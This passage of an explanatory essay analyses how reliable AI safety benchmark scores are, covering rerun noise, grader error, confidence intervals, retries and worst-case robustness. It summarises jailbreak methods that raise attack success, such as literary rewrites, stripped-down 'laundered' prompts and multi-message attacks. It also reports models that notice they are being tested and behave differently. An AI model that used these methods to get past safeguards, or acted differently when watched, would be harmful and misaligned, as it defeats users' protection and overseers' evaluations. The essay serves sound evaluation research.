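One such purpose is choosing a product. Vals AI states its sampling settings and explains how it used the fallback. A developer who plans to use Fable 5 in the same way, for similar science questions, can rely on the higher GPQA score and ignore the lower one.

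A benchmark run is also good for comparing two versions of a system. Weidener and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 and 4.7 with the same prompts, settings and graders. The newer version refused 23 prompts that the older one had usually answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. The choice of system prompt or grader may have affected both versions' refusal rates, but it is unlikely to explain such a one-sided change.

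A single run can also establish a weakness. Three models in RefusalBench refused only one of 75 attempts with the openly harmful prompts. A company that needs a model to refuse such requests can rule out those configurations. A good result supports a much weaker conclusion, because the same model might fail under another system prompt or without its classifiers.

Documentation does not show how the system would perform in an untested configuration, so the tester has to change the configuration and run the test again. When Weidener and colleagues did this with system prompts, Nova Pro's refusal rate changed enormously and Claude's hardly changed, which would have been hard to predict from the original run. The effect of changing the scoring rule also varies. Weidener and colleagues report that counting partial answers as refusals barely changes the models' overall ranking, but by their figures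 it moves DeepSeek R1 from last place to eleventh on the dual-use prompts alone.

Repeating tests in this way can be cheap. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate a model's full score on several benchmarks, at 1 to 3 percent of the usual cost. A tester could use the savings to try several system prompts, graders and settings.

Even a careful tester cannot document everything about a provider's service. The provider may not disclose which classifiers were running or what their thresholds were, and it can change them without notice. The tester can record the date, but a later reader may not know whether the system has changed since. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their method can detect when a provider has changed the model behind an API, which would at least show that an old score may no longer apply.

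## Chance in a single run

A second run can give a different score even if the tester changes nothing, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Chance usually has only a modest effect on the total score but a much larger effect on which prompts appear safe.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If, for a borderline request, the model gives a 60 percent probability to a token that begins a refusal and 40 percent to one that begins an answer, it will start to answer about four times in ten. The first few tokens strongly affect the rest of the response because the model continues from what it has already written.

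A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the more probable tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable one.

At temperature 0, the same prompt should always get the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes several users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order can affect the result. With ordinary computer precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The differences inside a model are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the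 model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of processors can also change replies at temperature 0.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these rounding effects are negligible for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that is almost certain to refuse a prompt should therefore keep refusing it, while a borderline prompt may be refused in one run and answered in another.

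### Two sources of uncertainty

A prompt's failure probability is the chance that it gets a harmful answer on one try. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) defines it for a particular model, prompt and temperature, so the same prompt may have a different failure probability at another temperature. One try shows only whether that answer was harmful, and a tester would usually see a refusal whether the failure probability was 0 or 10 percent. The attack success rate from a run estimates the average failure probability across the test prompts.

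That estimate can be off because of rerun noise, since the same prompts would produce a somewhat different number of failures if run again. The choice of prompts can also throw it off, because another equally reasonable set might have been easier or harder to refuse. Repeating the run reduces only the rerun noise. The US standards agency NIST makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, measured on the fixed set of test questions, and generalized accuracy, which covers a wider population of similar questions.

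Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two. For a test with n independent prompts and K tries at each, it becomes:

Variance of the score = [Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p) ÷ K] ÷ n

Here p is a prompt's failure probability, and variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. Var(p) measures how much failure probabilities differ between prompts, so it represents the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The second term, which contains p(1 − p), represents rerun noise. This noise is zero for a prompt that always or never fails and largest for one that fails half the time. Running each prompt more times shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change Var(p).

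### How precise one score can be

With one try per prompt, the formula simplifies to the standard error of a proportion, which covers both sources of uncertainty:

SE = √(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

Suppose a system answers 16 of 400 independent prompts harmfully, a score of 4 percent. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400), or 0.98 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 2.1 to 5.9 percent. If a tester repeatedly drew sets of 400 prompts from the same large collection, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate of harmful answers for the whole collection. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many prompts.

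If the system refuses every prompt, then s = 0 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails. Statisticians instead use the rule of three, which puts the upper 95 percent limit on the true failure rate at about 3 ÷ n after n independent trials without a failure. For 400 prompts, the limit is 0.75 percent. A system with that true failure rate would still refuse all 400 prompts about one time in twenty (0.9925⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

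Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for such cases and warns against concluding that the drug is harmless. A rate of 0.75 percent would mean 750 harmful answers to 100,000 requests like those in the test. A tester would need 3,000 independent prompts without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 0.1 percent.

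### Why related prompts widen the interval

The calculations above assume that each prompt provides separate information. Suppose instead that the 400 prompts are 100 requests in four wordings each. If a model that answers one wording nearly always answers the other three, the test contains little more information than 100 prompts would. When each group has m prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the standard error grows by this factor:

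√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, the interval around a score of 4 percent widens from ±1.9 to ±3.0 percentage points. At a correlation of 1, it widens to ±3.8 points, and the upper limit on the failure rate after zero observed failures rises from 0.75 to 3 percent.

Miller found that this correction nearly doubled the standard error on a test that asks the same mathematics questions in ten languages, and tripled it on one that asks many questions about each reading passage. Both tests measure ability, but safety benchmarks also reuse material.

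In the test of openly harmful biology requests by Weidener and colleagues, for example, seven models each refused all 75 attempts, which were five tries at each of 15 prompts. The published 95 percent interval for each model's refusal rate has a lower limit of 95.1 percent. If a model always treats a given prompt the same way, the test contains only 15 independent observations, and the same method gives a lower limit of about 80 percent. The right lower limit is probably between the two, depending on how much the model's behaviour varies between tries.

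Results can also be related because they come from the same model. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The interval around that estimate ran from about 15 to 30 when they allowed for related answers to the same prompt, and from about 6 to 78 when they allowed for related answers from the same model. The test produced more than 13,000 graded replies, but from only 19 models, four of them Anthropic's.

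### The same score from different weaknesses

Suppose 360 of the 400 prompts never fail and the other 40 each fail 40 percent of the time. The average failure probability is 4 percent, so a run should produce about 16 failures. The standard deviation between reruns is √(40 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 3.1 failures, which is about 0.8 percentage points. Most runs will have a failure rate between 3 and 5 percent, and someone who sees two or three of them may conclude that the system behaves consistently.

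But the failing prompts change from run to run. Of the 16 that fail in one run, only about six will fail again in the next, along with about ten new ones. After ten runs, each weak prompt has a 99.4 percent chance of having failed at least once (1 − 0.6¹⁰), so nearly all 40 will have done so. The average score is still 4 percent, but the share of prompts known to be weak has risen to 10 percent.

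Other patterns could produce the same first score:

| Failure probabilities of the 400 prompts | Expected score in one run | Standard deviation between reruns | Prompts that fail at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 always fail, 384 never do | 4% | 0 | 16 (4%) |
| 40 fail 40% of the time, 360 never do | 4% | 0.8 points | about 40 (10%) |
| All 400 fail 4% of the time | 4% | 1.0 points | about 134 (34%) |

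A tester with one run cannot tell these systems apart, although they need different repairs. If 16 prompts always fail, one run finds all of them. If 40 prompts fail only sometimes and the developer fixes just the 16 that failed in the first run, 24 weak prompts remain and the next run should still score about 2.4 percent. The difference also matters when people keep trying the same request.

Lowering the temperature would make the reruns agree but could hide the problem. Suppose one token decides the outcome of each weak prompt and has a 40 percent chance of starting a harmful answer. At temperature 0, the software would pick the refusal every time, apart from rounding effects. Every run would score 0 percent, although users at temperature 1 would get harmful answers 4 percent of the time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's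 behaviour and can bias the score. The tester should use the temperature that users will get.

### Larsen's repeated tests

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often real models change their decisions on the same prompt. He tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The 876 prompts came from two public collections of harmful requests, with no jailbreaks added. Each model answered each prompt under 20 combinations of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that start the random selection of tokens). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as refusal, partial answer or compliance.

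Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts got more than one label across the 20 settings. This includes prompts for which only one reply was labeled differently, so a large number of them were still fairly stable. On a stricter measure, which counts a prompt as unstable only if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label, 7 to 12 percent of prompts were unstable.

Some changes were only between refusing and partly answering. The average share of prompts that changed fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8 percent when he counted them as compliance. The rule for partial answers affects how stable a model appears, as well as its score.

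For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often one try gave the same label as the majority of five tries at the same temperature:

| Temperature | Prompts whose label changed within five tries | One try matched the majority | Majority of three tries matched the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

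The share of changed labels is based on Claude's grading, while the agreement figures are based on Llama 3.1 70B's, so the columns are not exactly comparable. The agreement figures are also somewhat inflated, because the single try was one of the five used to determine the majority label.

A single try nearly always gave the majority label at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it gave a different label for about one prompt in ten. Larsen recommends at least three tries per prompt, and more at high temperatures or for important decisions.

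However, the majority label is a poor guide to misuse. Each of the 40 weak prompts in the example fails 40 percent of the time, so with enough tries the majority label for all 400 prompts would be "refused", and a test that reported only majority labels would give the system a perfect score. Extra tries are more useful if the tester reports the average failure rate and the number of prompts that failed at least once.

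Higher temperatures made the models less consistent but not clearly more harmful. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate at temperature 1, possibly because some replies became less coherent. Broadwater found that the failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from about 8 percent at temperature 0 to 3 percent at 0.8. The rates for three other models changed little. He counted gibberish as a failure, and it accounted for most of GPT-OSS's failures at temperature 0.

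Stability also varied greatly with the type of request. Of the 112 prompts that Larsen's keyword search classed as about copyright, 89 percent were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Prompts with obviously alarming words tended to be more stable. Much of the instability therefore came from requests where it is debatable whether the model should refuse, so the overall figures probably overstate how often these models respond inconsistently to the most dangerous requests.

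### Noise and error in the grader

Some of the label changes came from the grader, Claude, rather than the model. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical replies five times for 154 prompts, but Claude labelled the replies inconsistently for nine of them. The grader therefore caused at least nine of the 81 label changes for Qwen 2.5 at that temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Claude was inconsistent on only one of 643 such prompts. Larsen had left Claude's temperature at its default of 1, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

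A grader can also be inconsistent at temperature 0. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts several times. The total score moved by about one point between runs, but on average 21.2 percent of the individual results changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Between the first two runs, 56 results moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled out. Choosing the better of two good answers is probably harder than recognising a refusal, so safety graders may well be more consistent. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that read images, scored the same replies three times and found that the averages barely changed.

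Random changes of this kind tend to cancel out in a large test, but more prompts or runs will not correct for a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient. Larsen had both graders, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude, label about 35,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5, and they agreed on 89.1 percent. But Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6 percent of the replies as compliance and Claude labelled 8.3 percent, a gap that chance cannot explain with so many replies. An attack success rate based on full compliance would therefore be about 50 percent higher with Claude as the grader.

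Graders do worse on unusual replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with 6,442 human-verified labels on replies to attacks, and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Many of their errors made attacks look more successful than they were. Graders also miss harmful replies, and *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of those replies could raise the share a grader missed by as much as 24 percentage points.

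The size of the error can also differ between the systems being compared. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) applied two common graders to attacks on 25 models and found that their disagreements depended on the model and the type of attack. A tester therefore can't always correct for a strict grader by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

When real failures are rare, most apparent ones can be grading mistakes, as with a classifier's flags. If a grader marks 1 percent of safe replies as harmful, a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would be measured as about 1.1 percent. A reviewer can find these mistakes by reading the flagged replies, which is manageable when there are few. Finding the harmful replies the grader missed is more work, because they are among hundreds it marked as safe.

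Graders are more reliable when models openly refuse or answer plain requests. In the main experiment by Weidener and colleagues, the three graders each chose a different label for only 2 percent of replies, and the final label in nearly all those cases was still some form of refusal or non-response. Error rates from attack tests should therefore not be applied to every benchmark.

### Do frontier models vary as much?

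Larsen tested models much smaller than frontier models, without surrounding classifiers, so his percentages are not estimates for a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. Better training could bring the failure probability close to zero for more prompts. A classifier may also block the same request every time, although a request near its threshold could still get different results if the model's reply varies.

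Tests of newer models suggest that the variation persists. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, reports four runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under attack on each of 824 combinations of task and agent software. The attacks succeeded every time on 359 combinations, never on 333, and only some of the time on the other 132 (16 percent). In an average run, 52.0 percent of the attacks succeeded, but over four runs they succeeded at least once on 59.6 percent of combinations. Based on these counts, the overall score would typically vary by only about 0.7 percentage points between runs if the runs were independent.

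In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), another test of agents, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3 percent of test configurations in one run and on 11 percent at least once in ten runs. The ten-run figure would have been about 26 percent if every configuration had the same 3 percent chance of failing, and 3 percent if the same configurations had failed every time. The actual figure falls between the two, so the result resembles the example with 40 weak prompts, in which a limited group fails some of the time.

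A chat model may vary less than an agent, because an agent takes more steps at which chance can change the outcome. But Broadwater tested ordinary prompts on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and three smaller models. With 100 tries per prompt at temperature 0, every model failed at least once on more prompts than it had with three tries. He also warns that server conditions may affect several tries at once, in which case 100 tries provide less information than 100 independent ones would.

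### What averaging can and cannot rescue

Individual results may flip between runs, but most people want the total, which is fairly stable because it averages over hundreds of prompts. In the example with 40 weak prompts, about 95 percent of runs would score between 2.5 and 5.5 percent. A single run would therefore be enough to distinguish that system from one that fails 20 percent of the time.

Averaging also makes comparisons more reliable, especially if two systems face the same prompts. A difficult prompt then tends to raise both scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in such comparisons, rerun noise is usually larger than the uncertainty from the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models scoring near 50 percent would need to differ by about 11 points to be statistically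 distinguishable in a simple comparison. Comparing them question by question and averaging many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang studied tests of ability, so the reduction may differ for safety tests.

The defence is weaker for small differences. Suppose two systems score 1 and 2 percent on separate sets of 400 prompts. The standard error of the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Rankings are even more sensitive to chance when many models have similar scores. In Yorke's test, three identical runs of the grader placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

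It also fails when the tester breaks the total down by kind of harm. If the 400 prompts cover ten kinds equally, each kind has only 40. A system that refuses all 40 prompts about biological weapons could still have a true failure rate of about 7 percent on such requests, which is a very wide margin for one of the most serious kinds of harm.

Individual results can be unreliable even when the total is stable. Suppose a provider updates the system that has 40 weak prompts, and the update changes none of the failure probabilities. About ten prompts that passed before the update will now fail, and about ten that failed will now pass. An engineer reading the list might wrongly conclude that the update had broken some protections and repaired others.

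The best use of extra tries depends on what the tester wants to learn. With 4,000 tries available, the tester could run the 400 prompts ten times each, which would narrow the interval around the score from 1.9 points either way to about 1.3 and reveal nearly all the weak prompts. Using the same tries on 4,000 independent prompts would narrow the interval to about 0.6 points either way, but would not directly show how often any one prompt fails. Even this narrower interval applies only to the kind of prompts the tester drew from.

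## Robustness across prompts

Attackers write their own prompts and can reuse any that work. According to the third premise, a score from a fixed list of prompts is therefore a poor guide to what attackers can achieve.

### Average and worst case

Suppose there are 100 harmful requests and a user could word each one in 50 styles, which makes 5,000 possible prompts. System A answers all 100 requests when they are worded in one particular style and refuses them in the other 49. System B answers five of the requests in any style and refuses the other 95.

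| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 5,000 prompts answered | 2% | 5% |
| Requests answered for an attacker who tries every style | 100 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

System A has the better average, but its weak style is a universal jailbreak. Someone who tries the styles in random order will find it after about 25 tries on average, and can then get any of the 100 requests answered on the first try. Real attackers may need fewer tries, because each reply helps them decide what to try next.

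A benchmark that covers 20 of the 50 styles, chosen at random, has a 60 percent chance of missing the weak one, in which case System A scores a perfect 0 percent. The worst case is at least as bad as the worst result a test finds, but a low average puts no upper limit on how bad it could be.

The misuser's skill determines whether the average or the worst-case result across prompts is more relevant. A casual misuser asks once or twice in their own words, so the average may be a fair guide if the list of prompts contains similar wording. A skilled attacker searches for the prompt that the safeguards handle worst, so the worst-case result is more relevant.

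### Why a confidence interval does not cover this gap

A confidence interval applies only to the collection of prompts that the test prompts were drawn from. No such collection is a random sample of future misuse, because there is no list of future misuse to sample from. Benchmark developers instead write the prompts they can think of or collect ones that others have used. Attackers also react to safeguards, so what they ask next year will depend partly on what providers block this year.

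Kaur (2026) argues formally in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that even a perfect test score puts no upper limit on a safeguard's failure rate in real use, unless we assume some link between the test prompts and the prompts attackers send. For example, a safeguard might fail only on one kind of prompt, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly everything attackers send. Attackers would then nearly always succeed even though the test found hardly any failures.

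Kaur also compared two widely used lists of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On one measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. This gap is only limited evidence against the benchmarks, because most people in the collection were using a chatbot for ordinary purposes, and a list of attacks should look different. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

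### The same tasks in other styles

Some researchers have kept the harmful tasks the same and changed only how the prompts present them. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, took tasks from AILuminate, an established safety benchmark, and had a language model rewrite them in five literary and scholarly styles. They then tested 31 models with single messages. The attack success rate was 3.84 percent on the original prompts and 55.75 percent overall. (The paper also gives 55.14 percent for the rewritten prompts alone. Adding the originals should have lowered that figure, so the two are inconsistent, but the difference is too small to matter.)

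The rate ranged from 37 percent for the least effective style to 65 percent for the most effective. Each figure is an average over a fixed list. An attacker who could try all five styles on the same request would probably succeed more often.

The grading may have inflated the increase. Three language models graded the replies and were told to mark a reply unsafe when in doubt. Most models plainly refused the original prompts, so the instruction would have made little difference there, but it could matter a great deal for the long, ambiguous answers that a literary task tends to produce. The benchmark also covers many harms far less serious than weapons. The highest rate of unsafe replies to the rewritten prompts, 69 percent, was for specialised advice about elections.

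The original prompts also hid large differences between models. On those prompts, Anthropic's models as a group and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, looked about equally safe, with rates of about 3 percent and 1.6 percent. On the rewritten prompts, their rates were 16.7 percent and 74.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 9.2 percent on the rewritten prompts, compared with 81.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

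Across all the models, 57 percent of the rewritten prompts about weapons of mass destruction succeeded, but none did against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's weapons classifiers may partly explain this, since the researchers used the models through public APIs.

### One message or several

A list can also miss attacks that need a conversation. Cisco tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single messages each, and separately with attacks spread over several messages. The two tests ranked the models differently, and for eight of the 15 the two attack success rates were more than 15 points apart. Five examples show the range:

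| Model | Single messages | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 have almost equal rates in the first column, but attacks over several messages succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate on single messages and the lowest on attacks over several messages.

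An attacker who can send several messages can also send just one, so their best result over a whole conversation can't be worse than their best result with a single message. The Nova results therefore cannot mean that longer conversations are safer. Cisco's multi-message attacks must have left out whatever worked so well against the Nova models in single messages. Neither test is simply a harder version of the other, and a model's rank depends on which attacks the tester included.

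Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers doubt models' built-in safeguards. It also deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and it says that the results do not estimate how often misuse happens or how a finished product with its own filters would perform. These choices affect the percentages more than the finding that the rankings differ. Small differences in rank mean little because Cisco ran only about 470 of the longer attacks on each model, in about 100 conversations, and eight models had rates between 8 and 16 percent.

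### Prompts that are too blunt or too hard

Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on alarming phrases that make a prompt's purpose obvious and that a real attacker would have good reason to avoid. More than 45 percent of AdvBench's prompts were also nearly identical to at least one other, so its 520 prompts provide much less information than 520 distinct ones would.

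When Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming language from the prompts but kept the harmful aim, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86 to 87.54 percent on AdvBench and from 10.55 to 79.10 percent on HarmBench. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was both unsafe and practical, so strict grading alone is less likely to explain the similar rise in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark. But in both studies a language model rewrote the prompts, and some rewrites may have asked for something slightly different or less harmful.

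Blunt prompts make a model look safer than it is on dual-use topics, where attackers can pass for professionals. In RefusalBench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the openly harmful biology requests but few of the dual-use ones.

On other topics, blunt prompts may be realistic. A person who wants help threatening a former partner may well say so, and a test of carefully disguised requests would then understate how often the safeguards stop such people. Golchin and Wetter argue that even attackers with little skill rarely use such obvious language, but that is hard to check without a collection of real attacks.

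Tests can also understate safety because developers choose hard cases. OpenAI's models had come close to perfect scores on its older tests, so it builds its main safety benchmarks around the kinds of real conversations that its existing models did not handle well. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model that fails 10 percent of the cases in such a test could still fail very rarely with ordinary users.

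### When the model recognises a test

A model may also notice that a prompt is part of a test and respond differently. If it becomes more cautious, the score will overstate its safety. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models instead comply more readily with harmful prompts when they detect a test and there seem to be no real consequences, which would make the score understate their safety.

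GPT-6 Astra often mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. OpenAI had the model continue 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks in a simulated environment. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group, found rates of 41.1 percent at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum in its own scenarios. Because of these rates and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model either way.

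All these figures come from tests of the model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its permissions, so it is unclear whether they apply to misuse refusals. Even in the coding tasks, recognizing a test does not seem to explain Astra's better results. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

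More direct evidence about refusals comes from Qwen3-32B, a smaller, open model. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave it 55 harmful prompts from FORTRESS, 500 times each. The model refused 34.7 percent of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6 percent when its reasoning suggested a test of its abilities, and 79.8 percent when its reasoning suggested that the user was testing its safety.

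These rates alone do not establish that recognising a test causes refusals, because the most blatant prompts may cause both. The researchers also picked the 55 prompts that made the model mention tests most often, so the effect on a typical benchmark is probably smaller. To test for causation, they inserted a sentence about a test into reasoning that had not mentioned one. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 percentage points between a sentence about a test of ability and one about a test of safety, but the paper contradicts itself about which sentence raised compliance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that thinking about a test can change the model's answer than evidence of the direction of the change.

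Other studies disagree about how much this matters. Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the research company Goodfire, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which mentioning a test had only a limited effect on how models behaved on benchmarks. The paper also describes an experiment in which training on documents about test design made models score as safer, although they never mentioned being tested. Counting such mentions may therefore miss part of the problem.

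### What a broad prompt set can predict

A defender of benchmarks could reply that a broad, varied and hidden set of prompts must predict something. If refusals depended only on exact wording, models that did well on one test would do no better than others on the next. Six models appear both in Cisco's test with several messages and in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark:

| Model | Cisco, several messages | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, rewritten prompts |
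|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43% with reasoning, 88% without | 54% |

The tests use very different attacks, yet GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast come last in both. The rank correlation is 0.71, where 1 would mean identical order. With only six models, unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 7 percent of the time, so the result supports the objection only modestly.

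A larger comparison seems to contradict it. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a combined score from nine fixed safety tests with the results of a benchmark that generates new adversarial prompts. The rank correlation was about zero (−0.04), and models moved an average of seven places between the two rankings. But the combined score mixed refusal tests with tests that run content-moderation classifiers on a model's output, and some models with strong safety behaviour did badly on the classifier tests. The result is a good reason to distrust mixed scores, but it does not establish that refusal tests alone fail to predict red-team results.

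OpenAI's prompt injection tests correctly predicted which of two models would do better against another set of attacks, but greatly exaggerated the gap between them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 percent. If every try were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries would be about 3 percent against Astra and 44 percent against Sol. When Gray Swan ran its own collection of 1,810 attacks, the estimates for 15 tries were 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol.

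Benchmarks are also more informative about common failures than rare ones. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system fails on 1 percent of prompts or only 0.5 percent. By Kaur's formula, 520 refusals in a row multiply the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but AdvBench contains many near-duplicates.

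Keeping prompts hidden stops developers from training on them, at least until the test ages, but hidden prompts may closely resemble public ones. Kaur therefore recommends also reporting results on whole families of attacks that the developer did not train against. OpenAI already does something similar in its fixed jailbreak tests. A small gap between results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks is better evidence of robustness than a low average alone. However, the test can include only attacks that someone has thought of, and experts searching for a universal jailbreak may think of others.

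## Robustness across users

A benchmark run usually simulates one kind of user, who sends each prompt once from an account with no history. The fourth premise is that real users differ from this one in ways that change the result. Some ask again after a refusal, and some have accounts for which the provider has made the safeguards stricter or looser.

### Asking again

If a prompt has failure probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries is:

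1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is the chance that one try gets an unsafe answer, the chance that all k tries get safe answers is (1 − p)ᵏ. For a prompt that gets an unsafe answer 4 percent of the time, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 50 tries is about 87 percent.

It is tempting to put a system's overall score into this formula, but the score is an average over many prompts and the formula needs the failure probability of one. Two of the 400-prompt systems compared earlier both score 4 percent. In the even one, every prompt fails 4 percent of the time. In the uneven one, 40 prompts fail 40 percent of the time and the rest never fail. If a tester repeats every prompt, the share that has failed at least once grows very differently:

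| Tries at each prompt | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 18% | 9% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% |
| 50 | 87% | 10% |

Using the average in the formula gives 87 percent after 50 tries for both systems, which is almost nine times the true figure for the uneven one. The error is always an overestimate, because repeated failures on the same prompt count only once, so a system whose failures are concentrated on a few prompts ends up with fewer broken prompts. Arena's test of open-weight agents found the same effect in real models. Within five tries, 28.8 percent of requests succeeded, about half the 56 percent that the average rate would predict.

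The uneven system is not safer against every attacker, though. An attacker who learns one of its 40 weak prompts has a 92 percent chance of getting an answer within five tries, and can share the prompt with others. No prompt works that well against the even system. If an attacker doesn't care which request gets answered and picks a new prompt at random each time, the average failure rate determines the risk, and both systems have an 87 percent chance of failing at least once in 50 tries.

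A tester cannot distinguish the two systems from one run, but could usually do so by retrying only the 16 or so prompts that failed. About six would fail again in the uneven system, and probably none or one in the even system.

### Forecasting rare failures

Requests are also repeated when millions of people each ask once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of requests a day. Its method uses a small test to predict how often the worst prompt in a much larger set will produce the unwanted behavior.

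The method needs an estimate of each prompt's failure probability, which a single pass or fail result can't provide. The researchers either generate many replies to each prompt or calculate the probability of a particular harmful reply from the model's token probabilities. Many prompts that a model nearly always refuses turn out to have a small chance of getting a harmful reply.

The next step is to see how the highest failure probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically fails one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 fails one time in 1,000 (10⁻³). With ten times as many prompts, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase:

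| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

These numbers are invented, and the real method uses more than two points. It converts each failure probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fits a straight line through the ten highest scores:

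log S(ψ) = aψ + b

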